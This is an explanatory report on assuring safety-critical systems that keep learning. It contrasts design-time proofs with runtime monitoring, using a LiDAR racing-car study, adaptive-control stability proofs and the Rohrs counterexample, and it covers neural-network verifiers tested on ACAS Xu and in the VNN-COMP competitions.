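# Proofs before deployment and monitoring in operation: two ways to assure systems that keep learning

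## What the two strategies are and what they must assure

Aircraft, cars and medical devices depend on control software, and engineers call such a system safety-critical when its failure could kill people or do serious damage. They usually assure the software by specifying what it must do, building it to behave predictably, and checking it exhaustively before anyone relies on it. Machine learning is hard to assure this way because a learned component gets its behaviour from examples or from trial and error, it may meet conditions that nobody considered during development, and its owner may want to keep changing it after it enters service.

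Engineers have two broad strategies for assuring a system that keeps learning. A *design-time proof* is a mathematical argument, made before deployment, that the system meets a requirement under stated assumptions. *Runtime assurance* monitors the system in operation and overrides it when it is about to break a safety requirement, often by handing control to a simpler system.

### A small car in a hallway

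Most of the vocabulary comes from one modest experiment. In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) trained neural networks to steer a small autonomous racing car around a square circuit of hallways. Each network's only input came from LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures the distance to the nearest obstacle along each of many rays, and its only output was a steering angle of up to 15 degrees either way. A constant throttle gave the car a top speed of about 2.4 metres per second.

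In control engineering, the *plant* is the physical system being controlled, here the car. The *controller* is the component that chooses the plant's next command, here the network. Ten times a second, the network turns a scan into a steering command, the command moves the car, and the movement changes the next scan. This cycle is called the *closed loop*. Safety has to be judged for the whole loop because, as Ivanov and colleagues point out, a network that passes every check in isolation is not enough to make the car safe.

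Four other words often get mixed up, and Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, separate them. Verification checks whether a system meets its requirements. For the car, the requirement is to stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls. Validation checks whether those were the right requirements, and a hallway with people in it would need more than a rule about walls. Assurance is justified confidence, built on evidence, that the system works as intended. Certification is a finding that it conforms to a set of standards. (*Model* validation is something else again: how well a model represents reality. It is the one that caused trouble in the hallway.)

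*Runtime Certification* (Rushby, 2008) describes certification a little differently, as a judgement that deploying a given system in a given context carries no unacceptable risk. That wording is more useful here because the system and the context are the two things that can change.

### The form of a design-time proof

Rushby writes the theorem behind such a judgement as

A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R

In words, assumptions A₁ to Aₙ and the system S together imply the requirement R. The car's version looks like this:

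- S is one particular network, with its weights fixed after training.
- A₁: the car starts somewhere in a 20-centimetre strip in the middle of the hallway.
- A₂: the car moves as a simplified "bicycle" model predicts, at constant throttle and with no sideslip.
- A₃: the hallways have known dimensions and 90-degree right turns.
- A₄: each LiDAR ray returns the true distance to the wall it points at, up to five metres.
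- R: for seven seconds, the car never comes within 0.3 metres of either wall.

The car can take one corner in seven seconds. A program called Verisig traced every position the car could reach from the starting strip, with a margin for approximation, and checked that none was too close to a wall. It succeeded for seven of the twelve networks that read 21 rays. The program ran out of time on four and crashed on the other. Neither failure shows that a network is unsafe.

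Then the team drove the real car. The real hallway had the right dimensions, but it had reflective surfaces, and the scanner registers a reflected ray as open space. The seven proved networks finished 64 of 70 runs without hitting a wall when most of those surfaces were covered, and 47 of 70 when they were uncovered. Two networks accounted for nearly all of the drop, falling from 9 successful runs out of 10 each to 0 and 2. The theorems about those two networks were still true, but they did not apply to that hallway because A₄ was false there.

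In the covered-hallway runs, the five networks without a proof finished 45 of 50 runs, about the same rate as the verified networks. The runs therefore support a link between verification and safe driving less strongly than Ivanov and colleagues suggest.

In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) distinguish abstract guarantees, which are about a model, from operational guarantees, which are about the real machine in its real surroundings. An operational guarantee follows from the abstract one only if the assumptions hold. They collected 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance. Of the labels they gave those assumptions, 53.8% concerned modelling and only 8.5% concerned sensing and perception, the kind that failed in the hallway. The papers rarely stated any condition on the neural network itself.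 The survey left out papers with no obvious guarantee, so the wider literature is probably no better.

### Three kinds of change

Change can undermine S or any of the assumptions. Which of these it undermines depends on whether and how the learned component changes.

A *frozen model* is one whose parameters no longer change once it is deployed. S does not change, so the danger comes from the assumptions. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions a model was trained and tested on and those it meets in use. Li and colleagues treat "no distribution shift" as an assumption that engineers can state, test and find false, like any other. Rushby expects violated assumptions to be the main source of failure in certified software. One way assumptions come to be violated is "software aging", in which the program stays the same while its environment changes. A frozen model in new conditions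 loses its operational guarantee because the abstract proof, though still correct, no longer applies to those conditions.

Fixing a broken assumption can also change S. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) returned to the same racing car, replaced the idealised scanner with a learned model of real LiDAR noise, and added a learned "denoiser" so that the original controller could still be used. The new proof therefore had to cover the denoiser, which the old proof did not include.

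Now suppose the car's owner retrains the network every month on new recordings and installs the result. This changes S, so the proof about last month's weights gives no guarantee for this month's, even if the hallway is unchanged and every assumption still holds. The same is true of test results. But the network is frozen between updates, so there is time for *re-verification*, which means checking after a change that an earlier proof or test result still holds.

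Verification can take a lot of processor time. For the 21-ray networks, Verisig split the starting strip into 40 or 100 slices and spent 1 to 2.5 hours on each, for a total of roughly 40 to 115 hours of processor time per network. These were small networks, verified with the tools of 2019.

Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, call this stage "evolution-time" assurance and try to avoid redoing everything. In their scheme, each claim in the safety argument is linked to its evidence and carries an estimate of the effort needed to replace that evidence. After an update, engineers sort the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, and find new evidence for the invalid ones. An alarm during operation can also reopen a claim. So far they have built only the design-time part and described the rest.

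*Online learning* changes the parameters while the system is in use. A guarantee about one set of weights no longer applies after the first update, which may come seconds into the drive, when the car can't stop for re-verification. For a proof to remain valid, engineers must include the learning rule in S and show that R holds for every network the rule could produce. The proof's assumptions may also stop holding, because a car that learns to cut corners goes places the earlier network never went, where its scanner returns readings that were absent from the original data.

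### The parts of a runtime assurance system

The best-known form of runtime assurance is the *Simplex architecture*, which has four parts. The *main controller* is the capable but unproven component, such as the steering network. The *backup controller* is simpler, and for the car it might only brake to a halt. The *monitor* determines during operation whether the main controller may stay in charge, and a switch passes control between the two controllers. The main controller is also called the "advanced" or "primary" controller, and the backup the "baseline", "safety" or "recovery" controller. A *safety filter* is a monitor that alters an unsafe command as little as possible instead of switching controllers.

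The monitor has to act while the backup controller can still keep the system out of harm for all later time. The states from which the controller can do this form the *safe set*, which engineers work out from a model of the system and the limits of its controls. Hobbs and colleagues describe a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything, so it has broken no rule, but it is already outside the safe set because no brakes can stop it in time.

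The safety argument doesn't depend on the internals of the main controller, which makes it attractive for a system that keeps learning. Hobbs and colleagues stress that nobody has to repeat the verification when the main controller changes. In terms of the theorem, S now consists of the monitor, the switch and the backup, and R contains whatever commands the main controller issues. Monthly updates and online learning no longer void the guarantee, as long as they don't change the monitor, the switch or the backup.

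A false assumption still does. If the car's monitor reads the same LiDAR as the network, a reflective panel hides the wall from both.

Runtime assurance also adds components that can fail, increases the evidence a certifier will want, and gives attackers more openings. Hobbs and colleagues advise against it where a simple controller would be enough or where engineers can verify the main controller exhaustively. They also do not accept it as a substitute for some confidence in the main controller.

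### Why each strategy needs the other

Hobbs and colleagues themselves raise the obvious objection that the monitor also needs checking. Adding a second monitor to watch the first leaves the same problem with the second. The usual answer is to keep the monitor, the switch and the backup simple enough to prove correct before deployment. Runtime assurance therefore still needs a design-time proof, but for a small, fixed component rather than a large, changing one.

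Proofs also depend on monitoring, because a finished proof rests on assumptions, some of which software can check while the system runs. In *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues give the example of an underwater vehicle that uses three learned components to follow a pipeline. Its proof assumes, among other things, that the obstacle detector never misses an obstacle, never reports a phantom one, and measures distance within a known error. Which of these assumptions matter at a given moment depends on what the detector is reporting. The assumption about missed obstacles is irrelevant while it reports an obstacle, and the assumption about distance error is irrelevant while it reports none.

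They propose estimating the probability that the relevant assumptions hold, using a method they had not finished building. The estimate would be a lower bound on the probability that the mission is safe, because a broken assumption removes the guarantee without necessarily causing harm. For example, with the reflective surfaces uncovered, five of the seven proved networks for the racing car still finished 9 runs out of 10.

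A monitor can only raise an alarm, so runtime assurance also needs something that acts on that alarm. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) states explicitly that deriving monitors and safety constraints from verified properties does not yet amount to runtime assurance.

A monitor also can't check every assumption. Rushby cites an incident on a Boeing 777 near Perth in August 2005. A unit that supplied motion data to the autopilot restarted using a routine that assumed at most one accelerometer was faulty. Two were faulty, and the autopilot began responding to essentially random inputs. To check that assumption directly, a monitor would have had to detect faulty accelerometers reliably, which is the hard part of the problem.

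Logic also limits what a monitor can enforce. A monitor can enforce "nothing bad happens" but not "something good eventually happens", because however long it waits, the good thing might still happen. Adding a deadline turns the second kind of rule into one that software can check, such as "the fuel pumps run at least once an hour".

Perception is harder for both strategies. Goodloe observes in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems* that a monitor can check whether an aircraft has stayed inside a permitted area, but not whether an image classifier has correctly recognised a bluebird. Nobody knows how to describe a bluebird's appearance in a form that a program could test against, so there is no R to prove or monitor.

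### The scale of the demand

Civil aviation shows how much safety these methods may have to assure. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) defines a catastrophic failure condition as one that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Such a condition must be "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody expects it to occur during the operating life of all aircraft of that type. The target is one occurrence in a billion flight hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour.

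The billion-hour target comes from round numbers. European advisory material, *AMJ 25.1309*, started from about one serious accident per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of those to aircraft systems, which gives one in ten million hours for all systems together. The International Federation of Airworthiness describes the last step, which assumes that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident and divides the allowance among them. The target of one in a billion hours therefore applies to each failure condition, not to the aircraft as a whole.

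A billion hours is about 114,000 years. The real driving in the hallway experiment consisted of 240 runs of at most seven seconds each, or at most 28 minutes in total. Hours logged before an update count only for the old version of the software, so a system that changes often keeps losing its record.

The FAA treats such numbers as a supplement to engineering judgement. It also requires designers to assume that any single component can fail on any flight, however unlikely that is, and to ensure that the failure would not be catastrophic. On a plain reading, a learned controller breaks this rule, no matter how good its record is, if it has no backup and its failure would bring the aircraft down.

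## Mathematical proofs about controllers that adapt

A proof that covers online learning has to be about the learning rule, and control engineers have been writing such proofs for about fifty years in the field of *adaptive control*. An adaptive controller has a fixed formula with a few adjustable numbers, called gains or parameters, and an *update law* uses measurements to adjust them while the plant is running.

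Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, trace adaptive control to autopilots of the 1950s, when fast aircraft met such a range of flight conditions that no single set of gains worked for all of them. An early update law, the "MIT rule" of 1958, moved each gain in whichever direction would reduce the current error. This could make the system unstable, especially when the adjustment lagged well behind the measurement. From the mid-1960s, researchers started with a stability proof and derived the update law from it.

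### The proof for a first-order plant

In *model-reference adaptive control*, the designer writes an equation, called the *reference model*, for how the plant should respond, and the update law adjusts the controller to make the plant follow it. Here is a small example with one state x, a control command u and an operator's instruction r. A dot over a variable means its rate of change.

- Plant: ẋ = −x + 2u
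- Reference model: ẋₘ = −3xₘ + 3r
- Controller: u = θx + kr

The plant's two coefficients are −1 and 2, but the designer does not know them. A designer who did would set θ to θ\* = −1 and k to k\* = 1.5, and the plant would then match the model exactly.

The *tracking error* is e = x − xₘ, which the controller can measure. The *parameter errors* are θ̃ = θ − θ\* and k̃ = k − k\*, which it can't. The update law is

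θ̇ = −γex,  k̇ = −γer

where γ is a positive number that sets the speed of learning. The proof uses a *Lyapunov function*, an energy-like quantity that is zero when all the errors are zero and positive otherwise:

V = ½e² + (θ̃² + k̃²)/γ

Nobody can compute V during operation, because it contains the unknown parameter errors. It is enough to show that V never grows.

1. Subtract the model from the plant. This gives ė = −3e + 2(θ̃x + k̃r). Most of the assumptions enter here: the plant really is first-order, the sensor reports x exactly, nothing else pushes on the plant, and some pair θ\*, k\* makes it match the model.
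2. Differentiate V. This gives V̇ = eė + (2/γ)(θ̃θ̇ + k̃k̇). The step treats θ\* and k\* as constants, so the plant must not wear or change.
3. Substitute the error equation and the update law. The terms containing θ̃ and k̃ cancel, which leaves V̇ = −3e². The cancellation requires the designer to know the *sign* of the plant's response to a command. With the wrong sign the two terms would add.
4. V never rises, so e, θ̃ and k̃ all stay bounded. V can't fall below zero either, so the total of 3e² over all time is at most V's starting value. If r is bounded, e can't change arbitrarily fast, and an error with a finite total and a limited rate of change has to die away to zero.

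If the gains start at θ = −0.65 and k = 1.14, with γ = 1 and no initial tracking error, V starts at 0.252. The tracking error therefore never exceeds 0.71, and θ stays between −1.50 and −0.50, whatever instruction the operator gives.

Annaswamy and Fradkov give the same argument for plants with many states. When the controller can measure only the plant's output, the standard proofs also require the designer to know both an upper limit on the plant's complexity and the plant's *relative degree*, which is roughly the number of stages of lag between a command and its effect on the output.

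V̇ contains the tracking error but neither parameter error, so the theorem does not prove that the gains reach their correct values. For that, the signals must be *persistently exciting*, meaning varied enough, over every stretch of some fixed length, to distinguish the effects of the different gains. Annaswamy and Fradkov count the absence of parameter errors from V̇ as a strength, because the plant behaves well before the controller has learned anything accurately. It is also a weakness, because if something other than a wrong gain causes the tracking error, no term in V̇ pulls the gains back.

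### The Rohrs counterexample

Charles Rohrs, Lena Valavani, Michael Athans and Gunter Stein challenged the first assumption. In *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1982), they concluded that engineers could not use with confidence any of the published algorithms they examined. Other researchers found errors in the simulations, and Rohrs and his colleagues corrected them in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1983). The 1985 journal version, which has the same title, has become a standard test for adaptive controllers.

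Their plant is the one in the worked example, with an extra piece that the designer has left out:

y = [2/(s + 1)] · [229/(s² + 30s + 229)] u

Here s stands for differentiation and y is the output. The first factor is the plant the designer knows about. The second is a fast, heavily damped response that dies away about fifteen times more quickly, and a designer would hardly notice it under slow commands. Every real machine has something like it, such as the lag of a motor or the bending of a wing. The second factor raises the relative degree from one to three.

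The reference model, the starting gains and the learning speed were those of the worked example. Rohrs and colleagues then varied the instruction r and a disturbance d added to the measured output:

| Instruction r | Disturbance d | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | none | unstable |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | none | no instability seen |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | unstable |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | a gain drifts for minutes, then unstable |
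| 0 | 3 (constant) | a gain drifts for minutes, then unstable |

Two mechanisms explain the failures, and both start in the update law, which multiplies the error by another signal and adds up the product over time. Suppose the error is a·sin(ωt + φ) and the other signal is b + c·sin ωt, at the same frequency. Their product does not average out to zero. Apart from its sign, which depends on the update law, the gain follows

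k(t) = k(0) + ½ac·cos φ · t + (oscillations of fixed size)

so it grows in proportion to time for as long as the two signals persist.

The first mechanism depends on timing. A first-order plant responds at most a quarter of a cycle late, so a correction always helps somewhat. The neglected dynamics add delay, and at 16.1 radians per second (about two and a half cycles a second) the loop responds exactly half a cycle late, so a correction increases the error. The growing gain amplifies the error, which makes the gain grow faster, until the loop amplifies its own signal and the system diverges. At 8 radians per second the lag is 133 degrees, less than the 180 degrees of half a cycle, and the same controller does not diverge.

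The second mechanism works at any frequency, including zero. A persistent disturbance appears in both the measured output and the error, so the two are correlated and the update law keeps moving the gain, even though the output appears to have settled. With the neglected dynamics included, a fixed feedback gain θ keeps this plant stable only between about −17 and 0.5, and a gain that keeps drifting eventually leaves that range. A smaller disturbance only delays this. The time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains in the output, so halving that disturbance quadruples the time.

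The protection disappears when a push d is added to the plant's equation. Step 3 of the Lyapunov proof then gives V̇ = −3e² + ed, which is positive whenever e is small and has the same sign as d, so V can grow as the parameter errors grow.

The gain can drift even when the plant has no unmodeled dynamics. In *Adaptive Control for Linear Uncertain Systems with Unmodeled Dynamics Revisited*, Nguyen constructs a slowly fading disturbance for a true first-order plant. The state shrinks to zero, but the gain still goes to minus infinity, passing −180 by t = 5,000 in one example. Anyone monitoring only the tracking error would see steady improvement.

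### Åström's reply

Karl Johan Åström, one of the founders of the field, accepted the simulations but disputed the explanation in a comment that the journal printed after the 1985 paper. A constant instruction carries only enough information to determine one parameter, but this controller adjusts two. Many pairs of gains therefore fit the data equally well, and the gains can drift along a curve of such pairs until the neglected dynamics make the loop unstable. A sinusoidal instruction determines two parameters, and the instability goes away if the instruction's frequency is low enough and its amplitude is large enough to outweigh the noise.

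The two accounts differ less than they appear to. In the first run of the table, the instruction is rich enough by the usual measure, but the system still fails because that richness is at the wrong frequency. Rohrs and colleagues make this point themselves, and Åström's condition on frequency allows for it.

Åström's practical advice matters more for systems that keep learning. Engineers often can't choose which instructions will arrive, so he suggests monitoring whether they vary enough for the controller to learn from them. When they don't, he suggests either adding small test signals or switching the adaptation off. He sums this up as "don't fit a model to bad data". This approach monitors the learning process, whereas the Simplex architecture monitors the commands.

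### The repairs and what they assume

Engineers already had reason to worry about adaptive control, since an X-15 research aircraft with an adaptive flight-control system had crashed in 1967. The counterexample led to a long series of fixes. Most limit the gains or add a term that pulls them back, and each requires information about the plant that the original proof did not.

- A *dead zone* stops the learning while the error is small enough for the disturbance to explain it. The designer must know how large the disturbance can be, and gives up any claim that the error shrinks below that level.
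- *Leakage* adds a term such as −σθ to the update law, which pulls each gain back towards zero. V then falls whenever the errors are large, provided that the disturbance is bounded. The pull continues when the gain is correct, so some error usually remains.
- *Parameter projection* stops a gain at a preset limit. The gain stays bounded whatever the plant does, but the correct gain must lie inside the limit and the designer has to know enough to put it there.
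- *L1 adaptive control* learns quickly but passes the resulting command through a filter that removes its fast components. Its basic proof needs known bounds on the unknown parameters and a filter that meets a condition calculated from those bounds.

A bounded disturbance does not represent neglected dynamics well, because their effect grows as the plant's motion grows. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, handle this with projection, which keeps the controller's gains within a fixed limit. This limits how strongly the neglected dynamics can feed back, so a Lyapunov argument works again from any starting state. The proof requires the neglected dynamics to satisfy an inequality that gets stricter as the permitted gains get larger. They extend the result to delayed commands, but in that case the inequality essentially requires a plant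 that is already stable without the controller.

*Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues, 2013) applies projection to the Rohrs plant. The controller adapts only the feedback gain, which is capped at 16.7 in magnitude, and keeps the other gain fixed at its correct value of 1.5. The paper proves that all signals then stay bounded for any bounded instruction and any starting state. In simulation, the 16.1 radian-per-second instruction no longer destabilises the system, but removing the cap brings the instability back.

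"Bounded" can be a very weak guarantee here. In that simulation, the gain climbed for about 23 minutes and then stayed near its cap. Under a constant instruction of 10, it moved in and out of the boundary region indefinitely. With the simulation's settings, a learning speed of one and signals of size around one, the proof's formula gives a bound on the tracking error in the billions. The formula is very pessimistic, and the simulated errors were far smaller, but a requirement such as "stay 0.3 metres from the wall" needs a much tighter bound than this theorem provides.

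Nguyen's repair, the *optimal control modification*, adds a damping term whose strength ν the designer can calculate. It also addresses another weakness of the original scheme, which tolerates less delay as learning gets faster. In one of Nguyen's examples, a delay of 0.002 seconds made the standard controller unstable, while the modified one tolerated up to 0.28 seconds. However, with the modified controller the plant settled at 1.5 when the reference model settled at 1. Nguyen describes this as a general trade-off in robust adaptive control, which gives up the guarantee that the error goes to zero.

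### Neural networks in the loop

The terms in step 3 cancel because each of the two gains in the worked example multiplies a measured signal. A neural network can keep this structure if only its last layer learns, since its output is then a weighted sum of fixed features. Annaswamy and Fradkov describe many proofs of this kind that use a V much like the one above.

Proofs are much harder when a network's inner layers also learn. The error then depends nonlinearly on the weights, and no update law makes the leftover terms in the proof cancel exactly. Proofs exist when this dependence is convex or concave, as with some simple networks, but they require more than the ordinary gradient method used to train most networks. In 2021 Annaswamy and Fradkov could point to very few results for networks whose inner layers adapt. They also say that stability is difficult to prove for controllers trained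 by reinforcement learning, or trial and error. The training objective is an average over disturbances that engineers estimate from samples, and the samples can miss a disturbance that destabilizes the system.

Another approach is to train a network to represent V instead of writing V by hand, sometimes training the controller at the same time. A *barrier function* can play a similar role for safety. It is positive in the permitted region, and if it satisfies a condition on its rate of change, the system can't leave that region. Training produces only a candidate function, so someone still has to check the inequality throughout the region. Annaswamy and Fradkov warn that even a small violation of V̇ < 0 can undo the stability argument. The resulting proof applies only to the controller as trained, unless it also allows for updates.

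One way to allow for updates is to use the slack in the inequality. Suppose V falls at a rate of at least m throughout the relevant part of the region. Suppose also that moving the weights a distance Δ from their checked values changes the command by at most LΔ, and that each unit of change in the command changes V̇ by at most G. Then V keeps falling as long as Δ < m/(LG). Learning can change the weights in any way within that radius, and projection can keep them there.

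The argument depends on using the *same* V for every permitted set of weights; checking each set separately is not enough. Rohrs and colleagues report that when the first run in the table went unstable, the gains were still well inside the range in which the linearised system is stable. The failure came from the gains moving while the signals oscillated, so an engineer who froze the controller at any moment up to then and tested it would have found nothing wrong.

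Even a shared V proves stability only for the equations used to derive it. For the plant without its neglected dynamics, and with no instruction, V = ½x² gives V̇ = (2θ − 1)x². V therefore falls as long as the gain θ stays below 0.5, however fast it changes. A gain of −1,000 would meet this condition, but the full plant is unstable at any gain below about −17.

### Numbers that only the plant can supply

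Both repairs of the Rohrs plant depend on knowing its "neglected" dynamics. Nguyen uses the factor 229/(s² + 30s + 229) to calculate that ν must be at least 0.117, and chooses 0.426 to leave a comfortable margin. Hussain and colleagues use the same factor to show that a cap of 16.7 is acceptable but one of 17.1 is not. These are sound demonstrations that the methods can work, but someone designing a controller for a new aircraft would have to get the equivalent of 30 and 229 by testing the aircraft, because they can't be derived from the mathematics of the update law.

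Testing also has a limit, because every model is wrong above some frequency. Rohrs and colleagues call it futile to try to model everything at those frequencies. A theorem can establish how an adapting controller behaves for every plant in a stated class, including plants with some neglected dynamics, but not that a particular machine belongs to the class or will still belong after ten years of wear.

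The 1985 paper ends by recommending that, until someone fixes how the algorithms react to disturbances, engineers consider using them only where stable control can be guaranteed by other means. These might include switching to "known stable backup controllers" or adding other "safety nets".

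## Tests of verification software on neural networks, before and after an update

The Lyapunov proofs in adaptive control rarely extend to networks whose inner layers learn. Engineers who want a guarantee about such a network usually freeze it and run a program called a *verifier* on the finished weights. The verifier takes a network f, a region X of possible inputs and a requirement on the output, and tries to establish that

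for every x in X, f(x) meets the requirement.

In practice, the verification software searches for a *counterexample*, an input in the set X whose output breaks the requirement. If it can show that there is none, it has proved the requirement. The most studied requirement is *local robustness*, where X contains every slightly altered version of one image and the network must give them all the same label.

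### A proof about two hidden neurons

Most of this work concerns networks of ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron adds up its weighted inputs to get a number z, then outputs z if it is positive (the neuron is active) and zero if it is not (the neuron is inactive). Once a verifier fixes the state of every neuron, the network reduces to a linear formula, whose maximum is easy to find. An exact search goes through the combinations of states, but n neurons can have up to 2ⁿ of them, so the time needed may grow exponentially with the size of the network. The 2017 study that introduced the verifier Reluplex proved that the problem is NP-complete, according to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026).

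*Bound propagation* is faster and less precise. It carries ranges of values through the network, layer by layer, and ends with a range that is certain to contain the output. Here is a network small enough to do by hand, with two inputs that each lie between −1 and 1:

- z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂
- h₁ = max(0, z₁) and h₂ = max(0, z₂)
- y = h₁ + h₂

The requirement is that y never exceeds 2.5.

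1. *Intervals.* Both z₁ and z₂ lie between −2 and 2, so h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 2, and y is at most 4. That doesn't settle the question. The bound is loose because h₁ reaches 2 only when x₂ = 1, and h₂ only when x₂ = −1.
2. *Linear bounds.* Over this range, a ReLU's output never rises above the straight line z/2 + 1. Adding the two lines gives y ≤ x₁ + 2, which is at most 3. The x₂ terms have cancelled, so the bound is tighter, but 3 is still too high.
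3. *Splitting.* Suppose neuron 1 is inactive. Then y = h₂, which is at most 2, and this case is finished. If neuron 1 is active, the linear bound is still 3, so split again on neuron 2. With both active, y = 2x₁, which is at most 2. With only neuron 1 active, y = z₁, which is also at most 2. This proves the requirement.

Step 3 is *branch and bound*, which most leading verifiers use. It computes bounds, splits the problem where they are too loose, and repeats.

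Suppose retraining raises one weight, so that y = 1.2h₁ + h₂. The proof for the case with neuron 1 inactive still holds, because h₁ is zero there. Someone has to work out the other two cases again, because the old proof doesn't show whether they still meet the requirement. Both now give a maximum of 2.4, so the requirement still holds. If retraining had instead raised the weight to 1.3, the input x₁ = x₂ = 1 would give 2.6 and the requirement would fail.

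### ACAS Xu, one output at a time and in flight

The best-known test case is an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft. Its designers first computed the advice as a large lookup table, then trained neural networks to reproduce it in about a thousandth of the space. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, describe 45 networks, each with six layers of 50 neurons. The system chooses a network according to its previous advice and the time left until the two aircraft are at the same height. The network then selects a weak or strong turn, left or right, or no turn, based on the distance between the aircraft, two angles and the two speeds.

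The Reluplex study proved requirements about single outputs of these networks. A typical requirement of this kind is that the network advises a turn if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. A network can meet this requirement and still advise a turn in the wrong direction. It can also give good advice that another of the 45 networks reverses a second later.

Bak and Tran therefore put the networks in a closed loop with the aircraft. They made assumptions that favoured the system, namely perfect sensors, instant obedience to the advice, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They counted a collision whenever the aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally at the same height. They worked backwards from the collision states, which they divided into 1,267,200 cells. For each cell, they calculated where the aircraft must have been a second earlier and ran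 the networks to see which of those positions would have produced the advice that led to the collision. They repeated this until no possible earlier positions remained or a path reached a starting point outside the system's range of 60,760 feet. To keep the number of positions finite, they rounded the aircraft's state before giving it to the networks, then replayed any collision they found without the rounding.

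They usually found a real collision in under a minute. In one, the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the system turned it back into it. In another, the advice changed from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the intruder wrapped round from −180 to 180 degrees. These collisions don't contradict the earlier proofs, which established a requirement other than collision avoidance.

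Bak and Tran proved the system safe when the aircraft carrying it flies at between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, or roughly 680 to 820 miles per hour. Few drones fly that fast. When they lowered the minimum to 950 feet per second, they found a collision at 964. The proof also applies only to the version of the system that rounds its inputs, though an operator could choose to fly that version, and it checks for collisions only once a second.

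Random testing would have missed much of this. Bak and Tran simulated 150 million encounters in which the aircraft were climbing or descending relative to each other. They saw about seven collisions, all with the system's own aircraft flying at 343 feet per second or slower.

Their method also suits systems that change, because it only runs the networks and doesn't analyse their weights. Engineers could repeat it after retraining. The successful proof took 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors.

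### How large a network verifiers can handle

Verifiers compete every year in VNN-COMP, where the organisers run all the tools on hardware of equal cost. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong answer, and gets nothing if it runs out of time. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that α,β-CROWN came first in July 2026, ahead of Vibecheck and PyRAT. α,β-CROWN combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor, and has won every year since 2021.

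In the previous round's main track, α,β-CROWN settled 2,575 questions, 1,493 of them with a proof and 1,082 with a counterexample. The lowest of the seven tools settled 1,101. These counts come from Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, who also list the networks. Here are some of them:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | What may vary |
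|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | the whole bounded state space |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | ranges of distance, angle and speed |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | every pixel value, by 1/255 |
| MetaRoom (indoor robot vision) | 466,000–7.4 million | 5,376 | camera position or angle, very slightly |
| VGG16 (photographs) | 138 million | about 150,000 | from one pixel to all of them |

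A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. One benchmark includes a network with 67 million parameters but only two inputs, so the region to search is far smaller than in an image problem. The benchmarks closest to what is required for a safety argument cover a controller's whole state space, and they use some of the smallest networks.

The team that supplied the vision transformers cut them down to two or three layers. It then discarded images that a simple method could already verify, along with those for which an attack found a counterexample. The resulting benchmark is good for comparing verifiers, but an engineer can't use a tool's score on it to predict how often a typical image classifier would pass. The competition also limits the tools to at most six hours per benchmark. Outside the competition, a single question can take several days, according to the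 developers of the verifier CORA.

Memory is another limit, which Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried to ease by splitting the work between two graphics processors. One method divided the calculation itself and cut peak memory on a very wide network from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes per processor. However, it had to fall back on interval bounds for some layers, and on a six-layer network the final bounds moved by more than 700, which left them valid but too loose to prove much. The other method divided only the storage of the weights. It gave exactly the same bounds as a single processor and cut peak memory by 34 to 39% on wide networks. In a full branch-and-bound search, though, most of the memory held extra numbers that the verifier keeps for each neuron, and neither method targets those.

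Better search gives similarly modest gains. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* that bounds nearly always improve as a verifier splits further, so the verifier can skip ahead several splits at a time instead of computing bounds after each one. This reduced the average time on 500 image problems by 17 to 30%. The saving is useful, but each extra neuron can double the number of cases.

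### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

The worked example used exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. In the 2025 competition, the organisers found counterexamples that broke a requirement on one machine and met it on another. They counted five wrong answers from NeuralSAT and none from PyRAT when a counterexample had to violate the requirement exactly. The counts rose to 17 and 2 when they added a tolerance, accepting counterexamples that fell short of a violation by up to a millionth. Some requirements that the tools had reported as proved then had counterexamples.

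Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample can overturn another tool's proof only if it breaks the requirement, with no numerical tolerance allowed, when the organisers run it on a fixed version of the software. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise because that software also rounds numbers.

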